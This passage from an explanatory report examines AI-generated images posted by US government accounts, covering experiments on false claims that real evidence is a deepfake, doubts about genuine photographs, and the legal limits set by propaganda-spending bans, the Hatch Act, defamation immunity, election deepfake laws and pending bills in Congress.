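Experiments suggest that the tactic can work. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five with more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022, which they summarise in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024). Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician had made offensive remarks. Some then saw a response, written by the researchers, that called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version argued that nobody can know what is true when there is so much misinformation, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

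In one of the studies, 44% of those who had read about the scandal and seen no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who also read a false claim that the story was misinformation, the figure was 32% to 34%. The claims raised support even among people from the opposing party. They were much less effective against video. In most of the video tests they made no clear difference, although in late 2022 the version that blamed opponents raised support somewhat.

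The benefit also has less to do with AI than the name suggests. A politician who called a story misinformation did better than one who apologised, but not significantly better than one who simply denied it. There is some evidence that a fact-check could cancel the benefit. All five studies took place before realistic AI video was widely available, and the politicians in them had left office.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) did find a dividend for video in a later experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read a made-up statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the false claim rated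 the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology. The false claim also made people more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

The difference is large, but some of it probably reflects the harm an apology does by confirming that the politician was drunk. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only about a sixth of the lie's benefit came from doubts about the video. The participants, most of them students, had also probably never heard of either politician, whereas most Americans already have a view of whether Trump tells the truth.

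A speaker's reputation can make the tactic fail. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a genuine leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Mohamed found that only about 2% of the most-liked comments under Ardol's statement accepted the claim. Many people thought the AI of the time could not have produced the recording's inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. Others pointed to Ardol's record. The comments are no more representative of the Sudanese public than those on the fake army recording, but Ardol's claim clearly did not silence his critics.

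The experiments are strong evidence that a false denial can help a politician facing a written report, but their results for video conflict. Nobody appears to have tested a denial by Trump, or whether his AI posts make such denials more convincing. Researchers could test both by showing some participants a selection of the posts, then showing everyone genuine footage that embarrasses the administration, with or without Trump's claim that it is AI.

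### Doubts about genuine pictures

Official fakes may also make it harder for a government to convince people that a genuine picture is real. In January 2026, after the United States captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Trump's account posted a photograph of Maduro in handcuffs. The photograph was real, but journalists hesitated to accept it, and The New York Times found that AI detection tools were of little help. Adam Rose, writing for the journalism institute Poynter (2026), attributed the doubt to earlier AI-manipulated pictures.

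That is plausible, since the account had posted dozens of AI-generated images and rarely labelled them. But deepfakes of Maduro were circulating at the same time, and a careful editor would check such an important photograph no matter who posted it. The journalists might have hesitated even if Trump had never posted an AI-generated image.

Their caution was also reasonable, because followers should trust an account's pictures less when it publishes fakes without labels. After the White House altered Levy Armstrong's face in a photograph, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked whether the administration had also altered photographs of Trump to make him look healthier, or military images to create a pretext for war. The group offered no evidence of either, but such questions are harder to dismiss when the White House has altered one photograph and won't explain why.

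It would be more harmful if people also began to distrust pictures from other sources. In January 2026, federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Days later, a genuine video of an earlier encounter between him and federal officers appeared, and many people online insisted it was AI-generated. Poynter treats this as a sign of spreading doubt, but nobody has shown that official posts caused that doubt. Some commenters may have rejected the video for political reasons and used AI as an excuse.

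The best experimental evidence that doubt can spread to real videos comes from Clark and Lewandowsky. In their second experiment, some participants read only a general reminder that deepfake videos exist. Those who then watched the real actor's confession rated Carter's guilt at 1.49, compared with 2.18 among people who saw no reminder, but they were not significantly more likely to think the video was a deepfake. The reminder seems to have made them give less weight to a real video without persuading them that it was fake. A realistic fake from the White House might act as a similar reminder, but a picture of Trump as a king might not, because it looks nothing like the evidence people normally rely on.

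Broader forms of trust seem harder to shift. Schiff and colleagues did not find that false claims of misinformation reduced trust in the media, and Grohmann, Halle and Appel found no direct effect either. Participants in the second study who thought the genuine video was manipulated trusted the media slightly less, but their distrust may have come first. In *False failures, real distrust*, a deepfake of an infrastructure failure raised Americans' distrust of their government by a modest 0.24 standard deviations and had no such effect in Singapore. However, that video made a government look incompetent rather than revealing that it had faked something.

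DiResta expects trust to split along party lines, as people decide what is true according to who says it. If she is right, a poll might find no change in average trust in White House photographs because Republicans had come to trust them more and Democrats less. To measure the effect of the images, researchers would have to track the same people for months. They could pay a random half to follow the official accounts, then test everyone's belief in genuine photographs from both the White House and independent news agencies. No such study seems to exist, so the claim that Trump's images have weakened trust in real pictures rests mainly on incidents such as the Maduro photograph.

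Rose thinks marking genuine pictures would work better than trying to label every fake. One method is to run the file through a formula that produces a short code, called a hash, and publish the code. Anyone who later receives the picture can run the same formula, and if even one pixel has changed, the codes won't match. Another method, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record of the file's origin and edits, in some cases going back to the camera. Few cameras and social networks fully support it so far. Such a record could have helped editors trace the Maduro photograph. But as Wu and colleagues point out, valid credentials show where a file came from but not whether the event in it took place, so the editors would still have needed other evidence of his capture.

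## What the law allows

Almost nothing in the Constitution stops the White House from posting AI-generated images, and in July 2025 it joked that nothing there stops it from posting "banger memes". But Article I lets the government spend only money that Congress has appropriated, and since 1951 Congress has barred agencies from spending it on "publicity or propaganda". Other laws restrict partisan work by federal employees and the destruction of official records. Few of these rules have much force against a president. By late 2026, no court or agency appears to have ruled that any of the AI-generated images broke them.

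### The government's own speech

The First Amendment stops the government from punishing or censoring what other people say, but it puts few limits on what the government itself says. Courts call this the government speech doctrine. In 2009, the Supreme Court held that a Utah city could display a Ten Commandments monument in a park and refuse one from a small religious group, because choosing monuments was the city's own speech. Without the doctrine, a health department that urged people to stop smoking might have to give tobacco companies equal space. The White House can therefore praise the president and mock his opponents, and the doctrine does not require its posts to be true.

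The government can't make other people speak for it. During the 2025 shutdown, the Education Department put partisan wording into its employees' automatic email replies, and a federal judge ruled that this violated their First Amendment rights, NBC News reported. Officials also can't use threats to make a private company silence someone, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024. The Christmas video that put journalists on Santa's "naughty list" would raise this problem only if officials had backed the mockery with a threat, for example to a broadcaster's licence.

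### The ban on propaganda spending

The current ban, section 718 of a 2026 spending law, covers direct and indirect spending by agencies and their contractors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, listed three forbidden uses of public money in *B-304228*, a decision on Education Department publicity. The definitions and past examples below come from *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026), a guide by Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against authoritarian government.

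| Forbidden use | What it covers | Past example | Closest AI-generated post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely partisan | Material with no connection to official duties, or designed to help a party or candidate | A contract to study whether the media portrayed Republicans as committed to education | Elizabeth Warren as Eva Perón, though it concerned support for Argentina |
| Self-aggrandising | Material designed to glorify an agency or official | An advisory committee hired a publicity expert, although its only job was to advise the president | Trump as pope or as a Jedi, on the White House account |
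| Covert | Material that hides an agency's role in producing it | TV stations broadcast an anti-drug office's stories as independent journalism | None known, since the official accounts post under their own names |

The flattering portraits look the most vulnerable to the ban. *Propaganda* (2025), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, applies it to giant banners of Trump. A picture of Trump as a Jedi costs far less than a banner, but GAO has advised agencies that there is no minimum amount, and Protect Democracy notes that even a retweet can count. Trump's own account is on a private network, but the ban could still apply if a salaried aide such as Natalie Harp posts for him during working hours.

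The deportation images are easier to defend. In 2018 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tweeted that Democrats had failed to block the confirmation of one of its officials. GAO's *B-330107* (2019) found the tweet lawful because, despite its political content, it was connected to the agency's business. By that standard, DHS can defend almost any picture about immigrants, however offensive, as connected to its work. The rule on covert material also does not cover the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, because the White House hid the change to her face but not its own role as publisher.

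The Government Accountability Office (GAO) cannot punish anyone. Spending on propaganda also breaches the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money Congress has not given them. An official who knowingly breaks that law faces up to two years in prison and a $5,000 fine, but the Justice Department would have to prosecute. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, wrote in *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases* that GAO's legal advice does not bind agencies. The office's earlier opinion, *Expenditure of Appropriated Funds for Informational Video News Releases* (2004), had cleared Medicare videos that GAO considered covert propaganda.

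The most serious dispute over the ban so far concerns three television advertisements featuring Trump that the government paid for in September 2026. One presents him as a tireless warrior against communism. According to *Experts Question the White House's Defense of Taxpayer-Funded Ads* (Gore, Farley and Robertson, 2026), the White House compared them to advertisements by earlier administrations, but some legal experts thought they were meant to influence the midterms. Four senior Democrats wrote to the White House telling it to withdraw one of the advertisements and disclose its cost (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *Top Appropriators Demand White House Immediately Take Taxpayer-Funded Ad Celebrating Trump Off*, 2026). CREW's *Trump’s taxpayer-funded propaganda ads violate multiple federal laws* (2026) describes a complaint about the reported use of DHS money.

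Bob Bauer, Barack Obama's former White House counsel, also considers the advertisements illegal, but in *The Illegality of Trump's Taxpayer-Funded "Public Service Announcements"* (2026) he expects any consequences to depend on Congress. If an openly government-funded television campaign brings no penalty, an AI-generated picture that an aide made in a few minutes is unlikely to bring one.

Members of Congress and campaigners have sent GAO other requests, mainly about partisan wording rather than AI. Common Cause (2025), a group that lobbies for open government, complained that the White House had used its website, email and social media accounts to blame Democrats for the shutdown. The Office of Sen. Alex Padilla (2026) published senators' objections to a White House appeal asking the public to lobby Congress, and House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained about an airport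 video that blamed long queues on a "Democrat shutdown".

### The Hatch Act

The Hatch Act, a 1939 law, bars most federal employees from working for or against a party or candidate while on duty or in a federal building, and from using their official authority to influence an election. The act exempts the president and vice-president, so it doesn't restrict Trump's own posts about Democrats. It covers the aides who run the White House account, although some senior staff may do political work during office hours.

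The Hatch Act has been applied to White House social media before. In 2017 the Office of Special Counsel, which enforces the act, warned Dan Scavino, then the White House social media director, about a tweet urging voters to defeat the Republican congressman Justin Amash. Most of the AI-generated images don't ask for votes, so it is less clear whether they violate the act. Michael Fallings, an employment lawyer, discussed a similar problem with government shutdown notices in OPB's *Trump administration uses taxpayer dollars to blame Democrats for government shutdown* (2025). He thought that merely mentioning Democrats was probably lawful, but that explicitly blaming their party and referring to the "radical left" might not be.

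Portside's *Agency Shutdown Messaging Draws Hatch Act, Antideficiency Act Challenges* reported that the campaign group Public Citizen filed nine complaints about such notices in the first three days of the shutdown. Scott Turner, the housing secretary, defended his department's notice as "just about letting the American people know what's going on", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump officials face complaint over website banners blaming shutdown on Democrats*. The Office of Special Counsel does not appear to have acted against anyone over an AI-generated image. If it acted against a White House aide, the decision could fall to Trump, who refused to dismiss his adviser Kellyanne Conway in 2019 when the office recommended it.

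### Could a person shown falsely in an official image sue?

Levy Armstrong has a stronger complaint than most people in the official images, because her picture was realistic and showed something that had not happened. Her lawyer called the picture "outrageous defamation", but she does not appear to have sued over it.

To win a defamation case, she would have to prove that the picture made a false statement of fact and damaged her reputation. In Gizmodo's *Can You Sue the White House Over an AI Deepfake?*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said that people normally treat a photograph as a statement of fact, but that damage is harder to prove because we might expect someone to cry during an arrest. If a court considered her a public figure, she would also have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the picture was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.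 Whoever added the tears knew they were false, but the person who posted the picture may not have known.

A false light claim might suit her better because it covers offensive falsehoods even if they don't damage a reputation. But Minnesota's supreme court refused to recognise such claims in 1998, so her lawyers would have to persuade a court to apply the law of a place that recognises them, such as Washington, D.C.

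Even a good claim would run into the government's immunity, because nobody can sue the United States for damages without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many wrongs by federal employees, such as careless driving by a postal worker, but excludes any claim "arising out of" libel or slander. Levy Armstrong therefore could not seek damages from the United States if the White House libelled her. Suing for emotional distress instead would probably not help, since courts look at what caused the harm.

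Someone who says an AI-generated picture on the White House account libeled them could try suing the aide who posted it. Under a 1988 law, the attorney general can certify that a federal employee was doing their job, which makes the United States the defendant instead. The case then ends because federal law doesn't allow libel suits against the United States. The certification would be hard to challenge, since running the account is the aide's job. Nor can anyone sue a president for damages over his official acts, under a 1982 Supreme Court ruling.

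This protection is less certain for Trump's own account. The writer E. Jean Carroll sued him over statements he made about her in 2019, while he was president. In 2023 the Justice Department declined to certify that he had made the statements as part of his job. A jury awarded her $83.3 million the next year, and Trump appealed. Someone suing over a Truth Social post could quote Karoline Leavitt's defence of the medbed video, "it's his social media". Trump's lawyers could reply with her statement that his posts represent official policy.

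A constitutional claim would probably fail too. In the 1970s, police in Louisville, Kentucky, put a man's photograph on a flyer of "active shoplifters," although no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that damage to his reputation alone did not violate his constitutional rights.

If a case got past all this, the government could still argue that the picture was a parody. The leading case concerns a fake advertisement in *Hustler* magazine, in which the preacher Jerry Falwell seemed to describe having sex with his mother. In 1988 the Supreme Court overturned the damages he had won, because no reasonable reader could have taken the advertisement as fact. The same reasoning would defeat a claim by Hakeem Jeffries over being shown in a sombrero, and probably one by Obama over being shown under arrest.

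The parody argument fits Levy Armstrong's picture badly. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the account "often posts memes to effectively communicate our message", but a court would ask how a reasonable viewer understood this particular picture, and nothing in it suggested a joke. Goldman called the argument "sophistry" but thought the government could still win with it. He may be too pessimistic, but the immunity rules would probably end the case before a judge considered parody.

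Private makers such as Xerias do not have the government's immunity. A person who only reposts their work may be safer, because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects internet users as well as companies from liability for material that someone else supplied.

### Laws on election fakes and intimate images

Gueorguieva and colleagues found that 26 states passed laws between 2019 and 2025 that prohibit deceptive AI content in elections or require labels on it. IANS's *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026) puts the number at 30 by July 2026. These laws bind ordinary people as well as candidates, but most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. Trump's account posted the sombrero video 13 months before the 2026 midterms, and Chuck Schumer does not face re-election until 2028.

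Nearly all the labelling laws also cover only "materially deceptive" content, which broadly means content that a reasonable person would think is real. That excludes the images of Trump as a pope or a Jedi. The Levy Armstrong photograph was deceptive, but she was not a candidate. States have little power to regulate how the federal government does its work, so even a law that covered the image might not bind the White House.

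Some of the laws have failed in court. One is California's AB 2839, which Gueorguieva and colleagues identify as the only one of them that regulates AI use after an election. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris advertisement using an imitation of her voice, challenged the law. A federal judge blocked most of it in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. California legislators were trying again a year later, according to The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026).

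Enforcement is difficult even against ordinary campaigns. New York requires political communications to disclose AI use, but Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor in 2026, ran an unlabelled advertisement in which AI-generated versions of two Democratic rivals walk through a park and discredit themselves. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August, according to *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026). Gueorguieva and colleagues found no overall association between laws like New York's and how much candidates used AI.

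Trump signed the main federal law on deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. "Intimate" refers to nudity and sexual conduct, so the law doesn't cover a fake picture of a clothed woman weeping, even if it humiliates her.

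### Deleted posts and platform rules

The Presidential Records Act binds Trump and his staff, and a similar law, the Federal Records Act, binds DHS. Neither law stops them from taking down a post if they keep a copy. A president who wants to destroy a record must first get the written views of the head of the National Archives.

Trump's account deleted the medbed video, the clip of the Obamas and the picture of Trump as a healer, and DHS deleted its "Mr. Singh" picture. Other people saved copies of all four, so preserving the drafts and approvals behind them is probably more important than preserving the posts. Harp's printouts could show what Trump saw before he approved a post. But courts have been reluctant to supervise a president's day-to-day record-keeping, and none appears to have ruled on these deletions. In August 2026 Protect Democracy sued DHS for records about its publicity, but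 it asked the court only to enforce the public's right to see them, not to rule on the publicity.

X's own policy allows it to label or remove altered media that could deceive people and cause serious harm, but users supplied the correction on the Levy Armstrong picture. Gueorguieva and colleagues also found no AI labels from X on the candidates' posts they checked. Truth Social has a reason not to discipline Trump, who is its parent company's largest shareholder.

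The government would struggle to force platforms to do more. Mei (2026) argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that courts treat a platform's decisions about what to publish, rank or remove as editorial judgement, and that laws overriding those decisions are probably unconstitutional. Mei considers this a failure of current doctrine and wants courts to rethink it.

### Bills in Congress

The bill that best fits the official images is the *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act*, or REAL Act, which Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, introduced in Congress in December 2025. It would require the president, the vice-president and all other federal officials to put a prominent, plain-language label on anything they publish that was made or changed with generative AI, and to explain briefly how it was made and with what technology.

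The bill exempts a post only if it is on a personal account and unrelated to official duties. The White House account would therefore have to label its picture of Trump as pope, while Trump might be able to post the same picture on his personal account without a label. Even there, he would have to label "Trump Gaza", because it concerned his foreign policy. The bill contains no exception for officials who don't know that a video is AI-made, so Trump could have violated it by posting the medbed clip even if he thought it was real. The bill covers only generative AI, so the White House would not have to disclose Levy Armstrong's tears if someone had painted them by hand.

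An official who broke the bill's disclosure rule would have to retract the post as far as possible and publish a correction. Employees could face discipline, but the bill sets no fine, and a president who broke the rule would mainly have to give Congress and his own budget office a plan for improvement. wtfvote.us' *To require disclosure of the use of content by Federal officials* listed no progress beyond referral to a House committee as of June 2026.

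Most of the 2026 bills are about campaigns. Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, announced the Securing Elections from AI Deception Act on 21 October in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, the bill would require simulated or altered video and audio of candidates to carry an "AI Disclaimer" or a symbol like the copyright sign. The sombrero video might need such a label, but the Levy Armstrong photograph would not. The Benton Institute's *Rep Shontel Brown Introduces Legislation to Protect Elections from AI Deception* describes an earlier version that relied on the Federal Trade Commission for enforcement. Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, so the commission would be unlikely to pursue him.

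In July 2026, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced the AI Ads Act, which IANS reported would ban AI content that fraudulently misrepresents candidates. Trump's account had shown Schiff in handcuffs a year earlier. House members introduced the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026*, also in July 2026.

A broader bill, the NO FAKES Act, would create a federal right over AI copies of a person's voice and likeness, with penalties for platforms of up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18 (Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026)). Versions introduced in 2025 exempted satire and parody, so the White House would probably describe its images as satire or parody.

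### Arguments for and against new limits

Supporters of new limits can point to gaps in the present law. The White House published a false picture of a woman it was prosecuting. She probably cannot sue, no election law applied, and no official is known to have been disciplined. EFF's *Beware* (2026) pointed out that the public might never have learned what happened if Kristi Noem had not posted the original. Foster argued for his bill by saying that Americans should be able to trust information from official sources (Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sessions Introduce Bipartisan Bill Requiring Government Agencies to Label Content* (2025)). Tim Whitehouse of PEER, a group that supports environmental staff in government, expected official propaganda to get worse "without any legal deterrence".

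The usual reply is that voters should punish politicians who publish falsehoods. Goldman thinks this "model is clearly broken down" and fears that voters may even reward them for it.

Free speech groups object to laws that force people to label what they say. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* cites a federal appeals court decision against a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate content. The groups' objection is strong against laws that cover private citizens, such as the one Kohls challenged, but much weaker against the REAL Act, because officials who speak for the government are not exercising their own right to free speech. A president could argue instead that Congress has no authority to dictate how he addresses the public, but DHS would find that argument harder to make because Congress created and funds the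 department.

There are also practical objections to labels. Viewers already know that a picture of Trump as a Jedi is fake, and a label spoils the joke. People who get used to labels may also trust unlabelled fakes more. In the experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky, warnings removed only part of a deepfake's influence.

Congress could avoid some of these problems with a narrower rule that forbids official accounts to publish realistic, undisclosed alterations of pictures of identifiable people, whatever software the editor used. That would cover the Levy Armstrong photograph but not the jokes. Someone independent of the president would have to enforce the rule, perhaps the people in the pictures. To let them sue, Congress would have to make an exception to the libel exclusion in the Tort Claims Act. Without the exclusion, officials who feared lawsuits might hesitate to warn the public about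 a dangerous product or a wanted man. But an exception limited to knowingly falsified pictures should not deter honest warnings, which don't need such pictures.
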